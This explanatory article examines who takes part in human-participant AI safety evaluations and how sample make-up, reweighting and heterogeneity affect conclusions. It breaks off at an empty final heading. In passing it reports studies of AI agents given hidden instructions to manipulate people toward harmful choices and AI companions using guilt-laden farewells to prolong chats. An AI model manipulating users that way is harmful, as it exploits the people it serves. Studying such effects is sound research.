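# Whose population counts when a safety evaluation recruits human participants

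## What do safety evaluations with human participants measure, and who takes part?

Most tests of an AI system look only at its output. A benchmark, for instance, gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Such tests miss risks that come from the system's effect on people, such as whether a chatbot changes a user's beliefs, whether users accept its mistakes, or whether it helps a novice do something dangerous. A human-participant evaluation is a test whose result depends on what recruited people believe, decide or manage to do. It is usually a randomised experiment, which assigns participants by chance either to use the system or to a control group.

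Suppose a developer reports that a conversation with its model moved participants' opinions by eight points on a 100-point scale. That figure describes the people who took part. A regulator who wants to apply it to voters in Brazil, or to pensioners in the country where the experiment ran, has to assume that those people would have responded similarly. An evaluation's target population is the group of people its conclusions are meant to cover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such experiments, recommends that every study name the population, task and setting its findings should apply to, and lists heavy reliance on easily reached participants as one of the threats to drawing wider conclusions.

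### Four kinds of evaluation

Persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers three of them, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, all fluent in English. They came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform where registered people choose paid tasks and studies. Manipulation experiments are similar, but they measure harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and had them discuss the problems with an AI agent. Some agents had a hidden instruction to push a harmful option. The researchers counted how many participants moved towards a harmful option.

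A second group of studies measures trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude that people report, while reliance is acting on the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they warn that people may do either regardless of how much they say they trust the system. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, mainly measured trust. They recruited 4,927 adults in the United States through Prolific in March and April 2024 and showed them answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group saw the answers labeled as written by generative AI, and another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result. Participants trusted the text less, on average, when it carried the AI label. Reference links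 raised their trust again, even when the links were broken or invented.

Studies of emotional dependence test whether a system keeps people talking when they want to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recruited Americans on CloudResearch's crowdsourcing platform, Connect. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent 0.23 further messages on average if the companion replied with a neutral farewell, and 3.60 if it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. A second live experiment had 1,160 participants. In the last experiment, 1,137 participants read a short exchange from an imaginary app instead of chatting, then rated how manipulative it seemed and whether they would stop using such an app. Dependence presumably takes weeks or months to form,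 so experiments that give people 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot test a mechanism that might lead to it.

Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a dangerous task or a stand-in for one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study that compared a pre-release model with ordinary internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, student and faculty mailing lists and social media, rather than through a crowdsourcing platform. Over 2,000 registered. The organisers checked each registrant's degree, coursework and experience with language models, and ended up with 527 usable red teams, the units that attempted the tasks. University recruitment is likely to remain common. *Measuring skill-based uplift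 from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies of this kind will use college students, who tend to be motivated and to know AI systems already.

### Frames and samples

A study recruits participants from a sampling frame, a list or pool that may not cover the whole target population, and nobody outside the frame can take part. The frame for the persuasion experiments above was English-fluent adults in the United Kingdom with a Prolific account, though a reader may want to know about British voters in general. Some researchers limit their conclusions to the people their frame covers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses the chat histories of people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker. It draws conclusions only about active, digitally literate ChatGPT users whom Clickworker can reach, and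 offers no estimates for whole countries.

Researchers can select participants from a sampling frame in several ways. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as the first 500 platform members to accept a study or the students in a lecture course. A quota sample also consists of volunteers, but the researcher fixes in advance how many to accept from each group, so that the sample matches the population on a few traits. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) used a quota sample of 200 Prolific participants, divided among 14 cells (seven age bands for each sex) in proportion to the US census. Quotas control only the traits that define the cells, here age and sex, so the sample could still differ from the population in income, schooling, political views and familiarity with AI.

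In a probability sample, researchers select people at random from the sampling frame, and each person in the frame has a known chance of selection. Statisticians can use those chances to calculate how much random selection could have shifted the result, and to correct for groups that the design selected more often. Those chances apply to selection and not to response, so the results become less reliable as more of the people selected decline to answer.

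The word "representative" may refer to any of these except the plain convenience sample, and authors use it freely. In their abstract, De Freitas and colleagues describe the participants in their experiments as nationally representative, although they ran the second live experiment partly to repeat the first with a nationally representative sample.

### How a person becomes a participant

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is the older of the two best-known crowdsourcing platforms. People open an account, which Amazon may refuse, and then browse a list of paid tasks that includes surveys and experiments among other work. Researchers can restrict a task to workers in one country or to workers with a high approval rate, which is the share of their past work that clients accepted. Eligible workers who want the task take places until none remain. The researcher then approves or rejects each submission,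 and workers with many rejections lose access to later studies.

On Prolific, which specialises in research, new members prove their identity and answer many questions about themselves. The platform uses the answers to offer them studies they qualify for, so researchers' filters determine much of who takes part. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) required US residence, fluent English, an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 earlier submissions. The submissions requirement excluded all newcomers. The study with the 14 census cells accepted only people on a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone.

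The wording of a recruitment advertisement also affects who takes part. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a manipulation study, advertised for 500 Prolific members "interested in chatting with AI to seek advice". More than half of those who came forward used AI daily or almost daily, and 0.6% had never used it. That sample suits a study of current heavy users but could hardly show how first-time users respond. The recruitment pool can also limit who takes part. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers tried to balance education across speakers of different languages, but too few Chinese participants were available on Prolific to do so at scale.

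Li and Aral's experiment used Prolific's representative-sample option, which sets quotas, in this case to match US adults on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific had trouble filling the quotas for rarer groups for a sample that large. People aged 65 or over made up 8.9% of the sample but 22.0% of US adults. The quotas did not cover political leaning, and 58% of participants leaned Democratic while 24% leaned Republican.

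Studies continue to lose people after they sign up. Li and Aral paid 4,993 participants, discarded 47 incomplete responses, and then removed 19 people who had finished in under three minutes. People who leave before random assignment change whom the result describes, and those who leave afterwards can also bias the comparison between groups, for example if the chatbot annoys sceptics into quitting but the control task does not. In the large persuasion experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that these people had kept their original attitudes, and the main results held.

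To build a commercial online panel, a survey company recruits volunteers through advertisements, partner websites and reward schemes and stores a profile of each. It then invites those who fit a client's quotas until the quotas are full. Such panels reach countries where the research platforms have few members, but they may supply many careless answers. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used one to recruit 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers excluded 1,212 people, about a third of the total, to reach the final 2,400. Of those excluded, 874 had failed an attention check.

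A probability panel recruits from a list that people did not choose to join, often a list of postal addresses. The company running the panel draws addresses at random and writes to them, sometimes several times, asking an adult in the household to sign up. Many panels lend a device or pay for a connection if the household has no internet. For each survey, the company then samples from the members. People who are not covered by the address list, such as homeless people, cannot be selected. The panel loses the most people at the first letter, which most households ignore. Some members also leave over the years or skip a particular survey. Unlike with other recruitment methods, the company knows whom it approached, so it can estimate who is missing.

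Follow-up studies lose participants no matter how people were recruited. The PRISM project, which collected people's conversations with language models and their ratings, recruited 1,500 participants across 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (2026) invited them back, and 530 took part. Nearly half of those 530 lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

Ethics rules exclude some people from these studies. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This is hard to object to, but those people may well be among the easiest to manipulate, and the results do not cover them.

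### Why convenience samples dominate, and how narrow they are

Practical constraints explain much of the pattern. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to research with human subjects, followed by lack of funding and access to participants. One interviewee had given up a study of human-AI interaction that would have cost $300,000; another estimated that a computational paper cost under $1,000. Models also change quickly, so a result that takes a year to collect may describe a system nobody uses any more. These constraints make a strong case for crowdsourcing platforms. The persuasion experiments reached nearly 77,000 people in about five months, more than most probability panels have as members, and samples of that size allow researchers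 to compare many models and prompts at once. But interviewees saw drawbacks to using crowdworkers and undergraduates, who are easier to recruit. One technical researcher thought that relying on them makes findings less relevant and less valid.

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, to describe the societies that supply most research participants. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) cites their finding that 96% of samples in psychology came from societies with 12% of the world's population. They objected both to this imbalance and to the way psychologists routinely presented results from these samples as facts about human beings in general.

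Audits of neighbouring fields have found much the same skew. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) cites a review of papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in which 73% of participant samples for 2016–2020 were Western, and notes that the non-Western share was rising. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) examined 827 studies in 749 papers from the leading conference on human-robot interaction, covering 2006 to 2022. Of the 272 study locations they could identify, 75% were Western, with 112 in the United States, while 42 were in Japan. A non-Western sample can still come from a rich, industrialised democracy, as Japan's do, and all but six of the 272 locations were in high-income countries.

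Seaborn and colleagues also divided each country's share of all participants by its share of the world's population, so that a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality they could establish, 6,363 were American and 171 Indian, which gives a ratio of roughly 15 for the United States and 0.1 for India. However, only 31% of the studies gave a location and 9% gave nationality, and the mix of nationalities may be different in the studies that reported neither.

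Recent reviews of AI studies mostly cover a single outcome or research area. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined over 200 user studies of systems that explain their decisions, and found that most had no diverse sample, showed no awareness that explanations might work differently across cultures, and generalised too broadly. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies in the same area; 61 did not report participants' ages and only 34 reported what they knew about AI. Raees and Papangelis, whose review is the closest to safety evaluation, found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used lay people or crowdworkers, with about 309 participants on average, and about half of the 22 acknowledged that as a limitation. Raees and Papangelis are concerned more with expertise than nationality, because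 a crowdworker judging an unfamiliar case for a small fee has much less at stake than a doctor or loan officer who takes bad advice.

### Levels and treatment effects

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluation reports a level or a treatment effect. A level is how common an attitude or behaviour is in a group, and a treatment effect is how much an intervention changes an outcome compared with a control group. In the emotional problems that Sabour and colleagues set, 42.3% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after participants talked with the manipulative agent, which is a level. With the neutral agent, 12.8% did. The difference of 29.5 percentage points is the treatment effect of the hidden instruction.

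A sample can misstate the rate of harmful shifts in each group and still get the difference between the groups right. If crowdworkers are more impulsive than the public, and this adds five percentage points to harmful shifts in both groups, both rates are five points too high, but subtracting one from the other removes the error. The error remains if impulsive people also respond more to manipulation, because the extra shifts are then concentrated in one group. A trait that changes the size of an effect is called a moderator. Li and Aral found that the effect of an AI label on trust varied with education, work in the technology industry, experience with generative AI and political leaning, with Republicans trusting the AI-labelled answers more than Democrats did. In a sample with more than twice as many Democratic as Republican leaners, the average effect gives the Democratic response more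 weight than it would have in an evenly divided electorate.

Safety decisions depend on both effects, such as whether a model adds to what a novice could do with a search engine, and levels, such as whether novices with the model can complete a dangerous protocol at all. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), which recruited Prolific workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, cautions that these workers may rely on AI more than the public does because they know the technology well. If so, the study's rates of over-reliance are too high as estimates for the public. The measured difference between a helpful and a deceptive assistant could still be about right if familiarity with technology does not change how people respond to deception.

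## When does an unrepresentative sample give the wrong answer?

Suppose that a population consists of several groups and that an AI system affects each group differently. The average effect in the population is the sum, over all the groups, of the group's share of the population times the effect in that group:

population effect = sum of (population share × group effect)

An experiment estimates the same sum with the sample's shares in place of the population's. Subtracting one from the other gives the error that comes from the sample's make-up:

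error = sum of ((sample share − population share) × group effect)

A skewed sample misstates an effect only if it is skewed on a moderator, a trait that changes the size of the effect. The groups' shares add up to 1 in both the sample and the population, so the differences between the two sets of shares add up to zero. If the effect is the same in every group, the errors from over-represented and under-represented groups therefore cancel exactly. For example, a sample with twice the population's share of graduates is wrong about an effect only if graduates respond differently from other people.

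This can change a safety decision. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot moves the opinions of experienced AI users by 3 points on a 100-point scale and those of newcomers by 9 points.

| | Effect (points) | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Newcomers | 9 | 20% | 60% |
| Average effect | | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |

If the regulator's alarm threshold is 5 points, the model passes on the sample's figure of 4.2 but fails on the population's figure of 6.6. With only two groups, the error equals the gap in shares times the gap in effects, here 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. Recruiting more people from the same platform would not reduce this error. A hundred thousand participants with the same mix would give 4.2 again, and the smaller margin of error would make the wrong verdict look more certain.

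The same skew can be harmless. With a threshold of 3 or 8 points, the sample and the population lead to the same decision. If the two groups' effects were 5 and 7 points, the sample would give 5.4 and the population 6.2, both above the threshold of 5.

Developers who have not measured the effect in each group can still work out how large the difference between groups would have to be to reverse the verdict. In the example, the population average exceeds the sample average by 0.4 times the gap between newcomers and experienced users. The sample average is 0.8 points below the threshold, so a gap of more than 2 points would reverse the verdict. Experts may disagree about whether a gap that large is plausible, but this is more useful than disagreeing about whether the sample is "representative".

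### Reweighting, and how it fails

If the researchers recorded which participants were experienced, they can correct the estimate by weighting each group by its share of the population, which gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6. The correction makes the estimate less precise because, in a sample of 1,000, the 200 newcomers now get 60% of the weight. If answers vary equally in both groups, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from 500 people in the right proportions.

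Reweighting works only if every relevant group is present in the sample and the researchers have measured the moderators. If the sample contains no newcomers, the researchers have no newcomer effect to multiply by 60% and can only guess it from the experienced users. A very small group is almost as bad. The manipulation study that advertised for people interested in chatting with AI had only about three participants who had never used it. If such people made up a fifth of the target population, those three would carry a fifth of the weight.

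Suppose the sample includes newcomers, but the researchers recorded only age and sex. If newcomers are somewhat more common among older people, weighting by age would move the estimate part of the way from 4.2 to 6.6. If experience with AI is unrelated to age or sex, the estimate would stay at 4.2 and still be wrong, even though the weighted sample matched the census. The researchers also need to know how common the moderator is in the target population, and censuses usually cover age, sex and schooling but not how often people use chatbots.

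Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may carry an experiment's result over to a population where they can observe people but not experiment on them. They call this transportability. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. The natural solution is to take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

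P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all ages z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment to x, and the star marks New York. This is the same reweighting as before, and it assumes that New Yorkers respond as Angelenos of the same age do.

That assumption is reasonable for age but can fail for a trait that merely stands in for age. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency is related to age but has no influence of its own on the outcome. Proficiency differs between the two cities. If the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The recorded data fit both explanations, so researchers have to know why the populations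 differ before they can decide whether to reweight. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw causal diagrams that mark each mechanism that may differ between the populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked explicitly assumes that it is the same in both, and critics can dispute that assumption.

Daily use of chatbots could easily be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose that knowing how often chatbots make things up protects people from a persuasive chatbot, and that most daily users in the country of the experiment have this knowledge. In a country where phone companies recently added a free chatbot to every contract, daily users may know no more than anyone else. An evaluator who reweighted by daily use would then overestimate their resistance. The simple formula is also wrong for anything the treatment changes, so researchers cannot use it to weight by the length of a conversation or by participants'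 trust in the chatbot afterwards.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested how well reweighting works in practice. They used two projects in which many laboratories had run the same social science experiments, with a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the data at the other, adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes the adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Lu and colleagues of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' recorded traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

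More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues' other main finding is that two sites usually differed less in the responses of people with the same recorded traits than in the traits themselves. They measured the gap in traits in standard deviations and the remaining gap in responses on a similar scale. A researcher can measure the gap in traits without running a second experiment, and so can use it as a rough ceiling on the remaining gap in responses and widen the margin of error to match. Intervals built this way performed well in both projects. However, the researchers limit this finding to cases where every site tries to run the same study in the same way. They give a counterexample in which one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people. Generalising from Prolific members to the public of another country seems closer to the counterexample.

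### The sign of an effect and its size

Some conclusions can be drawn from a less representative sample than others. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes generalising the size of an effect from generalising only its sign, meaning whether it is positive or negative. In the example above, both groups move towards the chatbot's position, so any mixture of them gives a positive average effect. A regulator who wanted to know only whether the chatbot persuades people at all could use either group or any combination of the two. Developers who want to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one also need only a sign, in this case the sign of the difference between the two models' effects.

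The direction of an effect can still fail to generalise if some group responds in the opposite direction. Suppose experienced users move 3 points away from the chatbot's position, while newcomers still move 9 points towards it. The sample would then move an average of 0.6 points away from the chatbot's position, while the population would move 4.2 points towards it. To guard against this, researchers can deliberately vary parts of a study and check whether the direction holds each time. The appendix to *Elements of External Validity* includes methods for combining such tests.

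Egami and Hartman also point out that a study has to generalise over treatments, outcomes and contexts as well as populations. A study could pay a perfectly representative sample of Brazilians to chat with a model for ten minutes about a policy they had never considered, and still provide little evidence about how a month of unpaid use would affect them.

### How often convenience samples agree with national ones

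The formula shows when a skewed sample could mislead but not how often it does. Political scientists have tested this by running the same survey experiment on different samples, typically asking participants about their views after they read one of two versions of a text. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) repeated 20 experiments on MTurk and on national probability samples, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.75. In *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity*, Krupnikov and Levine (2014) compared MTurk with the commercial panel YouGov. They found weaker agreement where they expected the treatment to affect subgroups differently, and their correlation was 0.41. The formula predicts this weaker agreement if the samples differ on the traits that define those subgroups.

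Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, investigated why results from MTurk and nationally representative samples usually agree. Either effects barely vary between people, so it does not matter who takes part, or they vary a lot but with traits unrelated to joining MTurk. The researchers took 27 experiments on nationally representative American samples, each with an MTurk replication, totalling 101,745 responses. They estimated the effects separately for 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

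Of 393 subgroup comparisons, 59 (15%) showed a statistically significant difference between the national sample and MTurk. Chance would produce about 5%, so some of the differences were real. But no comparison showed significant effects in opposite directions in the two samples. Within a single experiment, the subgroups with the largest effects in the national sample were mostly not those with the largest effects on MTurk. This makes sense if the subgroups hardly differed and chance determined their order. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples agreed mainly because effects varied little between people. If so, reweighting these experiments by demographic traits would have changed the results very little.

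They caution that all the participants lived in the United States and took part online, and that many subgroups were small, so the analysis could have missed modest differences. To make the experiments comparable, they had to reduce race to white and nonwhite, and age to three bands. They also reject the conclusion that any convenience sample will do for any treatment.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared differences between populations with other sources of variation. Their measure, H, is the factor by which a study's standard error would have to grow to allow for real differences between studies as well as chance:

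H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the error from chance and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If H is 1, the results differ only by chance. If H is 2, the correct margin of error is twice the reported one.

They had 70 estimates for populations, from projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiment on their own participants, including Many Labs 2 and three other Many Labs projects. The median H was 1.08, and only four of the 70 exceeded 2. They had 11 estimates for study designs, with a median of 3.36, from two projects that randomly allocated people from one population to different experiments testing the same hypothesis. In one of these projects, *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues used 45 designs and found that the results varied far more than chance would produce. They had five estimates for analysis, with a median of 4.08, from projects in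 which separate teams analysed the same data. At these medians, a study that reports a margin of error of 2 points would have to widen it to about 2.2 points to allow for variation between populations, 6.7 for designs or 8.2 for analyses.

These figures support using convenience samples, because they suggest that an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more by testing several kinds of conversation than several kinds of people. But the design and analysis figures rest on few studies, and the population figure comes mostly from students in Western countries. Many of the replicated effects were also close to zero, so they had little room to vary.

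H also depends on study size. True effects typically varied between populations by 0.06 standard deviations where Holzmeister and colleagues could express them on a common scale. In an experiment with 100 people in two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so H would be about 1.04 and the variation hardly matters. With 4,400 people, the standard error falls to about 0.03 and the same variation gives an H of 2.2. The largest AI persuasion experiments have tens of thousands of participants, so small differences between populations can easily exceed their reported errors. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, 0.06 standard deviations is 1.5 points. That could move a model that scored 4.2 past a threshold of 5, but probably not one that scored 1.

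Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, objected that any such estimate depends on the sampling frame. They calculated values of H between 1.7 and 9.6 for earlier experiments on a more varied set of samples. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, accepted that Western samples may understate variation but disputed the numbers, some of which came from comparisons of only two samples. They reanalysed the largest experiment, which had ten online samples and one laboratory sample, and added an effect that the original report had omitted. H ranged from 1.0 to 3.2, and from 1.0 to 1.7 once they removed people who had failed an attention check.

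That check removed more than a third of the participants, 2,401 of 6,438, so some of the fall in H comes from smaller samples. It is also debatable whether a safety evaluator should remove inattentive people, since many users of a deployed chatbot will be only half attentive. Still, the three samples from Prolific, including one from the United States and one from the United Kingdom, gave very similar results. Holzmeister and colleagues suspect that how platforms screen and pay people adds further variation. All the online participants were English speakers in three highly developed countries, so neither side had evidence about most of the world.

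### Do these results apply to conversations with AI?

Replication results apply best to short online tests of persuasion with American adults, because those tests closely resemble the experiments that researchers have replicated. For such a test, it seems reasonable to assume at first that a sample from an online platform gives roughly the right average effect. That assumption is less secure for other evaluations.

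In most survey experiments, everyone in the treatment group reads the same words. In a conversation, the participant writes half of the text and so helps determine the treatment. Suppose each chatbot reply moves any reader by half a point. People who enjoy chatting with AI and stay for twelve replies would move 6 points, and people who get bored after four would move 2. The conversation would have three times the effect on the first group, even though everyone responds identically to each reply. Platform members who have chosen a study about AI, type quickly and expect payment for finishing may well have longer conversations than the public would.

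The likely moderators are different too. The six traits that Coppock and colleagues could compare did not include experience with AI, which was one of the moderators in Li and Aral's experiment. Many safety evaluations also measure what people do rather than what they think. How much an assistant improves someone's performance depends on how well they could already do the task, and an expert has little room to improve. Evidence that reading a paragraph shifts different people's opinions by similar amounts has little bearing on that.

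Evaluators could test this directly by running the same live conversation with participants from a crowdsourcing platform and with a national probability sample. They would not have to repeat the comparison for every model. A few comparisons for each kind of evaluation would show where platform samples are good enough.

### Sherman's defence of convenience samples

In *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, the psychologist Jeffrey Sherman (2024) thinks that critics of convenience samples have overreached. He distinguishes applied research, which tries to solve a practical problem, from basic research, which tests a theory. Some basic research seeks only an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour is possible but not that it is typical. If a theory predicts that people stereotype more when distracted, the students in the laboratory should do so. If they do, the researcher may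 conclude that the data fit the theory, but not that people everywhere behave this way. Sherman compares this with cell biology, where researchers use genetically identical mice to reduce noise and do not worry whether those mice represent all mice.

He also argues that nobody has the money to test everything an effect may depend on, which includes people's motives, their state of mind and the wording of the task as well as their culture. Researchers who pay for a second country have to give up something else. He thinks researchers anywhere should be free to recruit whoever is nearest, so he is not favouring Western participants, and he adds that demands for diverse samples are hardest on researchers with the least money.

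Safety evaluators sometimes need to know only whether a harm is possible. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that an AI agent can manipulate some people into harmful choices, which is true even if the participants were unrepresentative. A developer could reasonably act on that finding without waiting for a national sample.

But a decision to release a model usually depends on how large an effect is, or on whether there is any effect. If the invented chatbot had no effect on experienced users but still moved newcomers by 9 points, a sample of experienced users would show no effect, while the effect in the population would be 5.4 points. A narrow sample can therefore reveal a danger, but it cannot rule one out unless the researchers have good reason to think that the missing groups respond no more strongly. If they know which group is most susceptible, they can recruit only that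 group, because a model that hardly moves those people will hardly move the population either. But that group is hard to identify, and ethics rules may keep its members out of the study.

Sherman accepts that applied research needs a sample that represents its target population. His examples are a programme to stop teenagers smoking and a medical treatment that began with research on mice. An evaluation that helps decide whether a company may release a product to the public is surely applied research, so by his own distinction his defence does not cover most safety evaluations. Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025), in *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology*, agree that convenience samples are useful for discovery, but argue that psychology as a whole cannot do without broad generalisation. They add that researchers should consider how far a result generalises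 whenever they interpret it, even if they never meant to generalise.

Sherman's argument about mechanisms is more useful to evaluators. He describes a 1981 experiment in which Chaiken and Baldwin induced University of Toronto students to behave in a pro- or anti-environmental way. Students with weak views on the environment then changed those views to match their behaviour, while students with firm views did not. Chaiken and Baldwin had thus used a narrow sample to identify a moderator, the firmness of a person's views, which researchers could look for in any other group.

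Evaluators could use platform samples in the same way. They could test whether knowing about chatbots' errors protects people from persuasion, for example by teaching a random half of the participants about those errors, and then run a cheap survey in the target country to find out how many people there know about them. The experiment and the survey would supply both parts of Pearl and Bareinboim's formula. The method still assumes that people with the same knowledge respond alike in both countries, and reweighting between sites has a poor record, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Testing it would require an experiment in the target country with enough participants to detect a difference.

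## How do crowdworkers and panel members differ from the public?

An evaluator has to know how platform members differ from the public before deciding whether to reweight a platform sample. In November and December 2024, researchers gave the same questionnaire on attitudes to AI, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, to two samples of US adults. They recruited 1,510 people through Prolific's "representative sample" option and 1,099 through Ipsos and other commercial panels, aiming to match the second sample to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

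Even after the researchers weighted the answers to match the census, the samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% in the panel sample. Prolific respondents also showed less moral concern for AI, saw it as less of a threat, and were less likely to believe that sentient AI already exists (11% compared with 17%).

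The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, for which the platform sets quotas. It differed from the panel sample on much else:

| | Prolific | Commercial panels |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Has a bachelor's or higher degree | 51% | 39% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
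| Hispanic | 8% | 18% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |

Prolific members were also more liberal, averaging 2.83 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), compared with 3.14 in the panel sample.

It would be natural to suppose that these traits account for the differences in attitude. The researchers tested this with a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups' averages into an explained part and a remainder:

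gap = sum of (difference in a trait's average × the trait's association with the attitude) + remainder

On the index of moral concern for AI, the panel sample averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51, a gap of 0.43. The traits in the model, including age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI, explained 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 points.

For some attitudes, adjusting for the traits in the model would have widened the gap between the samples. The panel sample scored 0.25 points higher than the Prolific sample on perceived threat from AI, but based on those traits it would be expected to score about 0.10 lower, so adjusting for them would have widened the gap to about 0.35. The researchers conclude that it would be hard to make Prolific data resemble the panel results by adjusting for demographics or by selecting Prolific members who know little about AI.

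The remainder may reflect unmeasured traits, but it may also reflect how people answer. The panel sample scored higher on all six indices that the researchers decomposed, including moral concern for AI and fear of it. Some panel members may simply agree with more survey statements, regardless of content. The survey did not test this explanation, but it remains possible because the panel sample also consists of volunteers. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Representativeness 2025* (2025) describes a panel recruited from a list of nearly all residential addresses, but the AIMS researchers used Ipsos' volunteer panel and similar ones. Their comparison therefore shows that two volunteer samples differ, but not which is closer to the public.

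All these results measure levels, such as the share of people who support a ban. A researcher who wants to know that share for Americans has good reason to distrust one or both samples. The survey contained no experiment, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive chatbot would have changed opinions in the two samples by different amounts.

### Why familiarity with AI matters most

Familiarity with AI is, of the traits on which the samples differed, the most likely to change the result of a safety evaluation. People who have caught a chatbot inventing facts may check its next answer, while people who have used one every day without trouble may have stopped checking. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that people familiar with AI are either safer or more at risk.

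The share of people who had talked with an AI was 35 percentage points higher on Prolific than in the panel sample. If a chatbot moved these people 4 points less than it moved everyone else, a sample with Prolific's mix would understate the effect on a population with the panel's mix by 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points. Prolific's representative option would not prevent this, because it has no quota for AI use.

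Evaluators could set such a quota themselves. About 240 people in the Prolific sample (16%) had none of the listed experiences, so evaluators can find newcomers to AI on the platform. But they would need to know how common newcomers are in the target population, and that share keeps falling. The panel sample's figure of 29% dates from late 2024, so a quota based on it would already be out of date.

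Familiarity with AI is also more than one trait. In the AIMS data, people with greater exposure to AI tended to perceive less threat, while those with more kinds of direct experience with it tended to perceive more. An evaluator who recorded only one of these measures could adjust a result in the wrong direction.

Few studies have directly tested whether familiarity moderates an effect. The closest is Li and Aral's experiment, which included experience with generative AI as a moderator but measured reported trust. For persuasion and reliance, the case for treating familiarity as a moderator rests mainly on plausible mechanisms. A persuasion experiment on Prolific could easily test this by recruiting equal numbers of newcomers and daily users and comparing the effects.

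If a developer only wants to know how a new model will affect existing chatbot users, a platform sample may match that population better than a random sample of the public would. The skew matters most for claims about the whole public, which includes people who will first encounter the system because their bank or phone company has installed it.

### Volunteer panels and random samples

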